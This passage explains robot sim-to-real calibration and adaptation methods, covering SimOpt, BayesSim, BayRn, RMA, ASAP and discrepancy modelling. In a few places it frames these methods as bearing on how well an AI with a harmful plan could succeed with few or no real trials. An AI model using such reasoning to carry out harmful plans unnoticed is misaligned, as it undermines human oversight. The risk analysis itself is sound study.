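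The drawer task needed only one update. In the first three real runs, the robot reached the handle and began to pull, but one finger pushed so hard from below that the gripper opened. After the update, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

Three real runs were enough for SimOpt to calibrate the simulator for the drawer and six for the peg, but all of them were attempts at the task, and the robot failed before it succeeded. ASID, by contrast, used a single probe. SimOpt's early failures were harmless because a missed peg can swing back, but it would be much harder to use SimOpt for a plan that allowed only one attempt.

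Many of the parameters barely changed during calibration. The average for the peg's density went from 400 to 400.07, though the average for the rope's bending damping rose from 0.01 to 0.49. The robot's joint compliance and joint damping became correlated, because more of one can offset too much of the other. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent this correlation, since it can be narrow for the combination of parameters that the data determine and wide for the combination that they do not.

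SimOpt can also adapt to conditions outside its initial range. In a simulated test, the researchers placed the cabinet 15 centimetres from where the first policy expected it, and the arm learned to open the drawer after three rounds, or five when the distance was 22 centimetres. Training on a fixed range wide enough to include those positions from the start would have produced the policy that reached the handle and stopped.

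### BayesSim: keeping several explanations

A Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot properly represent two very different settings that explain the data equally well. Ramos and colleagues give the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart. A long, light pole and a short, heavy one can behave similarly, and an average of the two may behave like neither. Their method, BayesSim, estimates a posterior that can have several peaks.

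Calculating a posterior usually requires the likelihood, the probability of the recording given the parameters. Most robot simulators can produce a recording from a set of parameters, but they have no formula for how probable a given recording is. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, avoids the need for this formula by running the simulator with many random parameter settings and keeping those whose output is close to the real data. With many parameters, hardly any settings pass, and the method becomes very slow.

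BayesSim instead learns to work backwards from recordings to parameters. It draws many settings from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and reduces every recording to a short list of statistics, such as the average change in each part of the robot's state and how closely those changes followed the robot's actions. It then trains a model on the pairs of statistics and settings. Given the statistics x of a recording, the model returns a weighted sum of Gaussians,

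q(ξ | x) = Σ αₖ · N(ξ; μₖ, Σₖ),

where each Gaussian represents one possible explanation and the weights αₖ add up to 1. Training maximises the average of log q(ξₙ | xₙ) over the simulated examples, which rewards the model for giving high probability to the settings that really produced each recording. Finally, the engineer enters the statistics of the real recording, and the model returns the posterior. The robot then trains in simulators drawn from it.

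For the cart and pole, 1,000 simulations were enough to produce a posterior that included both the long, light pole and the short, heavy one. For the sliding puck, the posterior density at the true friction was about ten times that of the uniform prior, and policies trained on the posterior did better around that friction value. For the pole's length, however, the posterior density at the true value was almost the same as the prior's, even with data from ten runs. This is to be expected if length and mass can compensate for each other.

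Ramos and colleagues tested BayesSim only in simulation, so the simulator's equations were exactly right.

### BayRn: searching for the range that works

SimOpt and BayesSim both look for parameters that reproduce a recording. BayRn, the method from Muratore, Eilers and colleagues' 2020 paper, ignores the recording and uses only the score that each policy earns on the real robot. It searches for the range φ that solves

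maximise J_real( θ*(φ) ),

where θ*(φ) is the best policy that training on the range φ can find and J_real is its average score in reality.

The search begins with five randomly chosen ranges. The robot learns a policy on each and runs each policy five times in reality. A program then fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. The model predicts the scores of untried ranges and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Using these predictions, the program picks the range with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, and the robot trains a policy on that range and tests it in reality. The search stops when the score passes a threshold or after 15 more rounds, for a maximum of 100 real runs.

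That is many more than SimOpt needed for the peg or the drawer, because BayRn learns much less from each run. In one experiment, a robot arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The arm followed a fixed sequence of movements without observing the ball, and a person scored each attempt 1 if the ball landed in the cup, 0.5 if it hit the rim and 0 otherwise. SimOpt could not be used here because it needs a recording to compare with the simulation. BayRn did better than training on a fixed randomization range, which sometimes failed unexpectedly.

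On the pendulum, the typical policy from BayRn, SimOpt or a fixed random range passed the researchers' threshold for success, although results from the fixed range varied much more. SimOpt sometimes got stuck in what Muratore and colleagues call a "downward spiral". An update moved the parameters to extreme values, the next policy was useless, and the poor data from its runs made the following update worse. BayRn avoids this problem, but a policy can score badly either because the range was wrong or because training in simulation failed, and BayRn can't distinguish the two.

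BayRn has an advantage if the simulator is missing something, because it can settle on parameter values that are physically wrong but produce a policy that works. A method that matches recordings does not directly select for such values. But each of BayRn's real runs is an attempt at the task, and it usually needs many. Of the methods described here, it is the closest to the long practice that optimists about AI risk expect an AI to need.

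### Using recordings that already exist

SimOpt and BayRn are online methods, which collect new data with each policy they train. Offline methods use a fixed set of recordings, which could come from a person guiding the robot by hand or from a policy trained for another task. DROPO, an offline method, replays the recorded actions in simulation, resetting the simulator at intervals to the real robot's recorded state so small errors don't build up. It then searches for the parameter means and variances that make the recorded movements most probable. The resets require sensors that capture the full state, which is often impossible when the task involves something like a soft rope.

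Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, compared these methods on four simulated bodies that had to hop, run or walk. The simplest had 4 unknown parameters and the most complex, a humanoid, had 30. A second simulation stood in for the real world. Each method could use at most five recordings of up to 200 time steps, about ten seconds of movement in total.

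With exact sensor readings and no other errors in the simulator, SimOpt solved all four tasks within five recordings. DROPO matched it with a single recording, about two seconds of data. When the researchers added sensor noise, DROPO still needed only one recording, but SimOpt did worse on the harder tasks because a bad intermediate policy sometimes derailed the process. BayRn failed on the more complex bodies, even though it started with the results of ten earlier policies, because five rounds were too few to search so many parameters.

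In a third test, Tiboni and colleagues set some of the parameters 20% too low and did not let the methods correct them. DROPO again did best overall, and SimOpt failed on the humanoid. BayRn beat the others on the simplest body, probably because it optimised the score directly and did not depend on accurate parameters. This was a fairly mild test of a faulty simulator, since the simulator still included all the right causes and had only some of their values wrong.

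Another offline method, DROID, replayed the recorded actions without resets. On the two-legged walker, the simulated body sometimes fell partway through, and comparing the rest of the run with the recording then meant little. DROID also tended to shrink its range to almost nothing, so in effect it produced a single estimate.

The researchers also tried other sources of offline data, replacing SimOpt's runs with random movements or an untuned policy. On the simplest body this made little difference once there was enough data, and on the walker DROPO was much less sensitive to the source than DROID. Calibration data therefore do not always have to come from attempts at the task, or even from trials run for calibration. But a walking robot moves its limbs whatever it does. Tiboni and colleagues point out that a robot that has to handle an object would at least need to touch it while collecting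 data.

### When the range has the wrong edges

All these methods need someone to set limits on the parameters before the search begins. If the true value lies outside those limits, the posterior may pile up at the nearest edge and look precise even though it is wrong. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2025) presents a way to detect and correct this.

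Their robot held a strip of soft silicone and had to whip it at a stack of six cubes and knock off only the top one. The motion lasted 16 control steps, too few for the robot to learn about the strip while moving. The unknown parameters were the strip's length and stiffness, and the robot observed the strip through a camera.

Kamaras and colleagues trained a first policy on a broad range of simulator parameters and ran it once on the real robot. That recording was the only real data used to calibrate the simulator for each strip. A version of BayesSim then refined the posterior over 15 rounds, each adding 100 simulations with parameters drawn from the latest posterior. After each round, the program checked how much of the posterior's probability lay close to an edge of the range. If the amount exceeded a small threshold (at most 0.5%), the program moved that edge outwards by a fifth of the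 range's width, as long as the new values were physically possible.

Starting with the widest possible range would have worked less well, because many extreme settings make soft-material simulations fail, which uses computing time without producing useful data. The researchers found the same problem in a predator-prey population model with four parameters. Wider ranges led to more failed simulations and less reliable estimates. When they deliberately set the wrong limits for two parameters, the estimates of the other two also got worse.

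They tested the resulting policies on four real strips, running each policy four times on each strip. They reported that moving the edges improved results on three of the four. The clearest gains were on the stiffest strip, where the original posterior had concentrated at the edges for both length and stiffness. On a short, soft strip that the original range already covered well, the adjusted version did worse. The policy calibrated for the longest strip moved too slowly to have its full effect on the top cubes, and it worked best on a different strip. With only four runs per combination, these comparisons are not very precise, but they show that one recording can reveal that the engineer's initial assumptions were too narrow.

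### How wide the range should be after a few trials

Fujinami and colleagues provide a mathematical account of the choice between narrow and wide ranges. They study linear quadratic control, in which the system follows linear equations like the one for the drifting system and the cost depends on the squares of the deviations and corrections. The engineer runs N experiments with random inputs, estimates the parameters, and designs a controller in one of three ways:

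- Certainty equivalence treats the best estimate as the truth.
- Domain randomization minimises the average cost over a range around the estimate.
- Robust control considers every parameter value in a region that very probably contains the truth, and minimises the largest amount by which the controller could fall short of the best one for that value.

The researchers ask how much the resulting controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. When N is large, the bounds on this excess are, up to constant factors,

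certainty equivalence and domain randomization: tr(H·I⁻¹) / N
robust control: d · ‖H·I⁻¹‖ / N.

Here I is the Fisher information from one experiment, H measures how fast the cost rises as the parameter estimates get worse, and d is the number of parameters. In the simplest case, where the parameters do not interact, each one contributes its error variance multiplied by how much its errors raise the cost. The first formula adds up these contributions, while the second multiplies the largest one by d. If only one parameter out of ten matters, the bound for robust control is therefore ten times as high.

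Earlier work had proved that no method can improve on the first rate. Domain randomization reaches it only if the range narrows as data accumulate, because the bound for domain randomization contains an additional term, 2·tr(V·H), where V is the variance of the range. If the range stays the same width, this term does not approach zero, however many experiments the engineer runs. Fujinami and colleagues therefore shrink the range's width in proportion to 1/√N, the rate at which the estimation errors shrink.

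The ranking changes when data are scarce. The formulas hold only after a minimum number of experiments, and for many systems that minimum is much smaller for robust control. Robust control's minimum depends partly on 1/r², where r is the radius around the true parameters within which a single controller can stabilize every system. Reducing the uncertainty to r takes 1/r² experiments, up to a constant factor.

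In the drifting-system example, r is large. A controller designed for the highest plausible value of a keeps the system stable for any range between 0.3 and 1.8, so a very rough estimate is enough. A theorem that covers all systems guarantees stability only if the estimate is within 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the true value. General guarantees can therefore greatly overstate how much data a particular problem needs.

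The researchers also ran 500 simulations of a system with three state variables. Robust control and domain randomization both achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did. As the data grew, domain randomization caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control lagged behind. In a simulated pendulum task, domain randomization again outperformed certainty equivalence when data were scarce. Fujinami and colleagues prove the early advantage only for robust control. For domain randomization, their proof requires a larger minimum number of experiments than for certainty equivalence, so the evidence for its early advantage comes from these simulations. Engineers still often use domain randomization because the calculations for robust control are difficult even for linear systems and do not extend easily to a full robot simulator.

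After a handful of trials, a planner should first check whether one plan works for all the parameter values that remain plausible. If it does, they can go ahead without knowing which value is right. The plan will usually be somewhat wasteful, like leaving early for the train, and further trials would mainly reduce the waste. A planner who cares only about succeeding can therefore stop measuring sooner than one who wants the best performance.

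If no single plan works across the range, as with the one-shot puck, planning cautiously does not help, and the planner has to take more measurements to narrow the range.

These conclusions depend on the range containing the real system. Fujinami and colleagues assume that the equations are right and only the parameters are uncertain, and they leave open how domain randomization performs when the equations are wrong. Many roboticists value it for that situation because they hope a policy trained on varied friction and mass will also cope with effects missing from the simulator.

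## Learning during the task and correcting the simulator

In most of the methods so far, the engineer calibrates the simulator before the robot carries out the finished plan. A robot can also skip separate trials by estimating the current conditions while it performs the task. Bao and colleagues treat this as a way to handle the errors that remain after calibration and randomization. The policy still learns across many varied simulators, but it also receives a running estimate of which of them reality resembles.

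### Estimating the conditions on the move

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, built an early version from two neural networks. The first is a "universal policy",

a = π(x, ξ),

which picks an action a from the robot's state x and the simulator's parameters ξ. During training, the program supplies the true parameters, so the policy can learn to push harder when an object is heavy, for example. Nobody can supply them in reality, so the second network estimates ξ from the last few states and actions and passes its estimate to the policy at every step. Yu and colleagues call this online system identification.

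The combination worked badly at first because the researchers had trained the estimator only on recordings in which the policy was given the true parameters and moved well. In use, a small error in the estimate made the policy move slightly wrong. The estimator had seen no such movement in training, so its next estimate was worse. The researchers solved this by letting the policy act on the estimator's wrong estimates in simulation and retraining the estimator on the results. After a few rounds, the two networks together did almost as well as a policy given the true parameters. All these tests were in simulation, with at most four unknown quantities.

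In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to a real four-legged robot. They wanted to avoid separate trials because a robot that cannot yet walk on rocks will keep falling while it collects data about them. They argued that even three to five minutes of such walking might be impractical because of the damage.

The robot re-estimates its conditions ten times a second from the last half-second of movement. The movement reflects these conditions because a joint's response to a command depends on the load, the ground and the strength of the motors. During training, a network compresses 17 numbers describing the conditions into 8 that matter for choosing an action, and the robot estimates only those 8. This partly avoids the problem of different parameters having similar effects on movement, because the robot does not have to distinguish conditions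 that require the same action.

In simulated tests, the conditions changed about once a second on average. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% for a policy that received the true conditions. Ordinary domain randomization succeeded in 62.4%, and a version that estimated the 17 numbers directly in 56.5%. A method that collected runs first and adapted to them afterwards succeeded in 41.7%, because it adapted too slowly. Calibrating before the task is of limited use if the system changes before the plan is complete.

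The researchers covered the real robot's feet in plastic and poured oil on a plastic sheet. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of attempts. In one recorded run, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, the estimate changed, and it recovered its gait using slightly more force at the knee.

### How far adaptation can reach

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, point out a limit of this approach. Real data change the policy's inputs but not the policy itself, so the robot can only select the best match among the dynamics it encountered in training.

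A behaviour learned for one condition sometimes suits another. Kumar and colleagues trained their robot with payloads of up to 6 kilograms, but it could carry 12, its own weight, with a high success rate. It also walked down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials without having trained on stairs. In one of the 2017 tests, a cart had to swing up a pole longer and heavier than any in training, and the policy did better with the estimator's output than with the true values. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator may have helped by switching between existing behaviours. But an engineer can't count on this, and Kumar and colleagues advise training on a range that covers whatever the robot will meet.

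Later work has mostly widened that range. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and then trained one small network to imitate them all. Training took about 36 hours on a laptop. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms without retraining. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies RMA's design to quadrotors. The same group's earlier policy, which did not adapt, had performed worse under disturbances outside its training range.

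When the range is wider, the robot may need more experience to work out where the real world falls within it. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory covers many seconds and carries over between attempts, so a robot that falls can use that experience in its next attempt.

The researchers tested LocoFormer on ten simulated models of commercial robots that were not in the training set, scoring its progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each robot individually. For a two-legged robot without ankles, the five seconds raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96. A policy that received a description of each robot's body but had a shorter memory averaged 0.78. The researchers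 also ran LocoFormer on four real robots, where it adapted within seconds.

### Surviving the first mistakes

Adaptation during the task works only if the robot can survive its early errors. LocoFormer, for example, can learn from a fall only if the fall doesn't break the robot. Eschmann and colleagues switch their policy, RAPTOR, on in mid-air to test whether a quadrotor would crash before the policy had identified it. Without thrust, a quadrotor drops about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 1.2 metres in half a second. A drone flying low could therefore hit the ground before it had collected the half-second of data that RMA uses on the ground. Eschmann and colleagues report that RAPTOR adapts within milliseconds.

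The feedback must also arrive before the irreversible step. In another of the 2017 tasks, a simulated arm had to grab a block of unknown mass and throw it to a height of 2 metres. The arm could sense the block's weight between the grasp and the release, in time to adjust the throw. A person sliding a mug can likewise feel the friction while still pushing, but not the friction of a tablecloth that the mug reaches after they let go.

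This limits what adaptation can do for an AI with a harmful plan. Adaptation removes the need for separate probes, but the data come from the attempt itself, so the plan is already under way when the learning starts. It would help most with plans made of many small steps that the AI could correct along the way, and least with a plan that depends on a single action.

### Correcting the commands

Engineers can also use real recordings to change more than the simulator's parameters. They leave its equations as they are, attach a small neural network, and train the network to correct for the difference between simulated and real behaviour.

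Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, put this correction in the robot's actions. If f is the original simulator, the corrected one is

s′ = f(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

where s is the state, a is the action the policy chose, and Δ is the learned correction. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so that the simulated robot can jump but the real one can't. The network learns to weaken the leg commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot fails in the same way. The policy then trains in this corrected simulator and learns to cope with weak motors. On the real robot, the engineers remove the correction, because the real motors are already weak.

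A humanoid robot performed movements it had learned in simulation while cameras tracked its position. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator and rewarded the network for using small corrections to bring the simulated robot close to the recorded states.

Learning a correction for all 23 joints took more than 400 recorded clips in simulation. The researchers could not collect that many on the real robot because energetic movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. So they used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage is hard to model.

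The correction reduced the average error in body position during a kick from 61 to 50 millimetres. It also reduced the error from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement that was not in the data, a basketball player's celebration that involves balancing on one leg. These hardware tests compared the retrained policy only with the original one, so they don't show whether fitting a few parameters would have reduced the error as much.

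### Matching distributions of joint readings

Dao and Fern wanted to correct a simulator without tracking the robot with cameras. Most methods compare real and simulated recordings moment by moment. This is difficult for legged robots because a tiny difference at the start soon grows large. If the real robot starts walking with its left foot and the simulated robot with its right, the recordings disagree at almost every moment, even if the simulator is perfect.

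Their method ignores the order of events and compares how often each joint reading occurs. Two robots with the same gait will spend about the same share of the time with a knee bent at 30 degrees, whichever foot they start with. To measure the difference between two sets of readings, the program sorts each set from lowest to highest and compares them in pairs:

W = (1/n) · Σ | xᵢ − yᵢ |,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th lowest real and simulated readings. Suppose the real knee angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated ones are 33, 12 and 21. After sorting, the differences are 2, 1 and 3 degrees, so W is 2 degrees. This quantity is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. The program calculates it for each joint's position, speed and command, after putting all the readings on a common scale. It averages the results over the joints, adds the three averages together, and searches for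 the change to the simulator that makes the total smallest.

The researchers first tested this between two simulators by trying to recover six known friction and inertia values. They added noise to the motors and shifted the recordings slightly in time. At the highest noise level, the method's average error was 19%. Comparing the same joint readings moment by moment gave an error of 86%, and adding the body's exact position and speed to that comparison still left an error of 38%.

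For the tests on a real four-legged robot, they used a residual actuator model, which adds a learned correction to the turning force of each motor:

τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d·q̇ + Δ(recent positions and speeds).

Here q is the joint's angle, q̇ is its speed, and a is the angle that the policy requests. The first two terms are the standard controller, which pushes the joint towards the requested angle and damps its motion. Each corrected joint has its own small neural network, Δ. The correction can therefore depend on how the joint has just been moving, which a fixed friction value does not allow.

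The robot collected 64 recordings of four seconds each under random walking commands, a little over four minutes in total. In one experiment, the researchers tied a spring to a rear leg and corrected the simulator only for the joint it affected. In the other, the unmodified robot walked on its hind legs. They then retrained each policy in its corrected simulator. In the final tests, the robot followed a constant command for four seconds, and the researchers measured by hand how far it ended up from where it should have been.

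| Command | Spring, before (m) | Spring, after (m) | Hind legs, before (m) | Hind legs, after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Backwards | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sideways, one way | failed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sideways, the other way | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Turning, one way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Turning, the other way | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

On its hind legs, the robot drifted by an average of about 0.49 metres before the correction and 0.14 metres after it. The distances here combine the reported errors along the two axes. Drift while turning was already small before the correction, and in one case it increased. The large reductions are clear, but the small differences mean little because the measurements are accurate only to about 5 centimetres and there is only one figure for each command.

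During data collection, the robot with the spring could not walk sideways at full speed in one direction. Recordings at lower speeds were enough to correct the simulator, and after retraining, the robot could walk at full speed in that direction. So gentle trials can sometimes prepare a robot for a harder movement that it has not yet managed.

Dao and Fern aim to make the simulator accurate around the states and actions that the tested policy produces, rather than everywhere. If retraining changes the behaviour a lot, the robot may reach states and actions that the data did not cover. The procedure can then start again with new recordings, which requires more real trials.

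The method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot. Digit fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, so the researchers had no recordings of successful backward walking. The search could not find a correction that reproduced the falls, and Digit fell in the same way with the retrained policy. According to Dao and Fern, adding recordings of falls would not have solved the problem, because a robot can fall in many ways. The search could also match such data by making the simulated robot fail for a physically meaningless reason. The method therefore needs a first policy that works well enough to provide informative data.

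### Fitting parameters or learning a correction

Whether it is better to fit physical parameters or train a neural correction depends on why the simulator is wrong. When Dao and Fern changed only friction and inertia in a simulated test, fitting six numbers worked almost perfectly, while the neural corrections at best gave no improvement because they were much harder to optimise. When they added a simulated spring, the neural corrections improved performance, but policies trained with the fitted values did far worse than the original policy because no friction value could imitate the spring.

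Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, compared the two approaches on a single real motor, testing them on movements left out of the fit. The errors are in milliradians (one milliradian is about 0.06 degrees).

| Model of the motor | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Neural model trained on a test stand | 14.2 |
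| Three fitted parameters | 8.7 |
| Neural model with about 1,200 parameters | 7.5 |
| Action correction in the style of ASAP | 7.2 |

Fitting three numbers gave most of the improvement over the test stand, where engineers measure a motor's force directly, mostly at steady speeds. Recordings of ordinary movement contained the accelerations that those measurements lacked. The fitted parameters were also more dependable than the neural model. They came out almost the same in 25 fits with different starting values, whereas the neural model's error rose to 25.5 milliradians at one training setting.

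The researchers then fitted three parameters for a small walking robot and retrained its policy. Over ten runs of seven seconds each, the robot walked 1.64 metres on average, compared with 1.12 under a policy trained on the simulator's default settings, and its unwanted rotation fell from 109 to 27 degrees. The walking test included no other comparison, so it doesn't show how a learned correction would have performed.

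Gao and colleagues compared the approaches on whole-body movement, but used a second simulator in place of reality. When they replayed one second of recorded commands, the average position error was 81 millimetres without calibration, 78 with fitted parameters and 38 with the action correction. After retraining, the correction's advantage depended on the movement. For moderately difficult movements in one of the two test simulators, the errors were 115 millimetres with fitted parameters and 112 with the correction. For the hardest movements they were 165 and 129, and the policy without calibration, at 148, did better than the one with fitted parameters.

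A third approach in the same experiment added the correction directly to the simulator's predicted next state. It reproduced the one-second recordings better than fitted parameters did, with an error of 68 millimetres. But policies trained with it failed on a third of the hardest movements, while those trained with fitted parameters completed them all.

A fitted mass or friction value has a physical meaning, so it carries over to new movements if it is right. SPI-Active's parameters carried over to jumping even though some were wrong. A neural correction has no physical meaning to support it outside its training data. ASAP's correction still helped with a movement it had not been trained on, perhaps because the ankle linkage affects many movements similarly. An engineer who is planning a robot's first leap and has only a few recordings of ordinary walking would usually do better to fit a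 few parameters than to train a neural correction, as long as the simulator already includes everything that matters in the leap.

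## When the simulator leaves something out

A simulator can match every trial so far and still leave out something that affects only the final task. More trials of the same kind won't reveal it, and they may make the engineer more confident in a bad plan.

### A puck with two frictions

In the earlier puck example, one shove at 2 metres per second gave a friction coefficient μ of 0.2. Using that value, the sliding formula gave a launch speed of 3.43 metres per second to reach a mark 3 metres away, with an expected error of about 6 centimetres. Suppose that μ on this table actually depends on speed, and is 0.2 when the puck moves slower than 2.5 metres per second and 0.3 when it moves faster.

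The trial shove never reaches 2.5 metres per second, so it gives the same result as before, and the player takes the same shot. This time the puck slides

(3.43² − 2.5²) / (2 × 0.3 × 9.8) ≈ 0.94 metres

while it slows to 2.5 metres per second, and another

2.5² / (2 × 0.2 × 9.8) ≈ 1.59 metres

before it stops. It ends up 2.53 metres from the hand, 47 centimetres short of the mark. The miss is about eight times the error the player expected.

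A player might repeat the trial shove 100 times. If the measurement errors are independent, averaging cuts the expected error of the long shot from 6 centimetres to 0.6. The puck still stops 47 centimetres short, which is now almost 80 times the expected error.

Statisticians use the term model discrepancy for the error that remains in a simulator even at its best parameter values. With μ = 0.2, the formula has no discrepancy at low speeds, but above 2.5 metres per second the discrepancy grows with speed.

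| Launch speed (m/s) | Predicted distance (m) | Actual distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2.5 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 3.0 | 2.30 | 2.06 |
| 3.43 | 3.00 | 2.53 |
| 4.0 | 4.08 | 3.25 |

If the player had made the single trial shove at 4 metres per second, the formula would have given μ = 0.25, which is wrong at every speed. But a shot aimed with that value would stop only 4 centimetres past the mark, because a 3-metre slide has nearly the same mix of fast and slow movement as the trial. A simulator that leaves out a cause can predict well near the conditions of its calibration data, even when its fitted parameter has no physical meaning.

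### Adding a term for what is missing

The standard statistical treatment of this problem comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In its basic form, it describes each observation as simulator plus discrepancy plus noise:

y(x) = η(x, ξ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here x is the condition of the trial (the launch speed, for the puck), η is the simulator's prediction with parameters ξ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is the measurement noise. Averaging repeated trials reduces the noise, which changes from one repetition to the next, but not the discrepancy, which stays the same under the same conditions. This is why 100 slow shoves did not help.

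Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a Gaussian process, the type of statistical model that BayRn uses. In this model, δ has similar values at similar launch speeds. Where there are no data, δ usually varies around zero by some typical amount.

That typical size strongly affects the uncertainty about the long shot. Suppose the player believes that the formula is usually wrong by about 30 centimetres at speeds far from any tested so far. The best prediction is still 3 metres, but its uncertainty grows from 6 to about 31 centimetres, so a miss of 47 centimetres would not be very surprising. If the player instead assumes a typical size of 5 centimetres, the same miss is six times the stated uncertainty. The slow shoves can't show which belief is better. A program that estimated the typical size from them would put it close to zero, because the formula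 fits them perfectly.

The extra term also makes the parameters harder to determine. A player could explain the slow shove with μ = 0.2 and no discrepancy, or with μ = 0.25 and a discrepancy of 20 centimetres. Li and Xiong (2026) state in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that without restrictions on δ, any parameter value can fit the data exactly with some discrepancy.

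Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the consequences in 2014 using an imaginary "simple machine". Their simulator made the machine's output proportional to its input and ignored losses that reduce the real machine's output. When they fitted the simulator without a discrepancy term, the parameter estimates and predictions were biased and overconfident. O'Hagan's lecture slides, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), show what happened when they added a zero-mean Gaussian process to represent the discrepancy. Predictions within the range of the data became reliable, but the parameter estimate was still biased, and extrapolation remained unreliable without realistic information about the discrepancy. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) summarises the result as showing that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

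Such knowledge doesn't have to be very detailed. A player who knows that fast pucks on similar tables tend to stop early could aim a little long, or at least expect to fall short. But that knowledge comes from experience with other tables, and more slow shoves on this one can't replace it.

Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the Kennedy-O'Hagan method can give unreasonable parameter values but is more robust when predicting the real system's response. A planner who intends to stay within the tested conditions may therefore not need the right parameters.

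Li and Xiong want the right parameters because they hope to predict beyond the tested conditions. Their method splits the discrepancy into parts,

δ = α(x) + β(x) · (ξ − ξ*) + r,

where ξ* is the true physical value of the parameters. The term α is the error that would remain even at ξ*, the β term is the error caused by using a wrong value, and r covers effects too curved for the β term to describe. The data alone can't separate these parts. The method therefore needs an assumption about the average of α over chosen parts of the tested range, and by default it sets that average to zero.

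Li and Xiong applied the method to mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints fine patterns on computer chips. They report that it accurately predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far above those in the calibration data and did much better than existing methods. This is encouraging for cases where the same causes operate both within and beyond the range of the calibration data. On the puck table, the default assumption holds at low speeds, so the method should recover the correct low-speed friction of 0.2. The long shot would still miss, because the friction that stops it short does not appear in the data.

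### Programs trained only on simulations

A cause missing from the simulator creates a further problem for methods such as BayesSim, which learn to infer parameters from simulated examples alone. Suppose such a program receives the distances a puck slides after two shoves, one at 2 metres per second and one at 4. In every simulation with constant friction, the faster puck slides four times as far. On the real table the distances are 1.02 and 3.25 metres, a ratio of 3.2. The training examples include no such pair, so they don't determine what the program should return. It might produce a narrow posterior in the wrong place.

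Statisticians call a simulator misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the real process. The player could detect the problem here by comparing the real recording with the simulated ones, since the simulator cannot produce a ratio of 3.2. This check uses no extra trials, but it works only if the missing cause has affected the recording. Shoves at 1 and 2 metres per second would give a ratio of exactly four, so the check would miss the problem.

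*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct the mismatch with a small set of real cases whose true parameters are known from separate measurements. For the puck, these might be a few tables whose friction an engineer has measured with an instrument. The method, RoPE, uses those cases to learn which features of real and simulated recordings correspond, then matches real recordings with the simulated ones they most resemble. On four synthetic problems and two real ones, it gave uncertainty ranges that were narrow enough to be useful and reflected the remaining error reasonably well.

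A small amount of real data can help even when the simulator's equations are wrong. But RoPE needs direct measurements of the quantities that calibration is usually meant to infer, and the measured cases have to resemble the new one. Measurements from tables tested only at low speed would not help the program calibrate for a fast puck.

### Forty-eight parameters and five experiments

Biologists have argued over whether a few well-chosen experiments can calibrate a simulator with dozens of unknown parameters, and whether its predictions then improve. Much of the argument concerns a model of how rat cells respond to two growth factors, EGF and NGF. Most of the model's 48 unknown parameters describe the speed of chemical reactions.

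*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White and colleagues, 2016) describes the model's early success. Its developers fitted it to 63 data points, which left the parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million, but it still correctly predicted the results of new experiments. The physicist James Sethna and colleagues call such models "sloppy", meaning that some combinations of parameters are many orders of magnitude more uncertain than others. Predictions can still be good if they depend mainly on the well-determined combinations.

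An analysis of 17 biological models had suggested that this uncertainty might be almost impossible to remove. Even with noise-free, continuous measurements of every chemical, the worst-determined parameter combination was more than a thousand times as uncertain as the best-determined one. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) replied in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* that the choice of experiments caused the difficulty.

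The candidates were 164,500 simulated experiments on the growth-factor model. Each combined a dose of EGF, NGF or both with a hundredfold increase or decrease in the amounts of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. A search program then repeatedly added whichever experiment determined the most remaining combinations, until none were left. Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters to within 10%.

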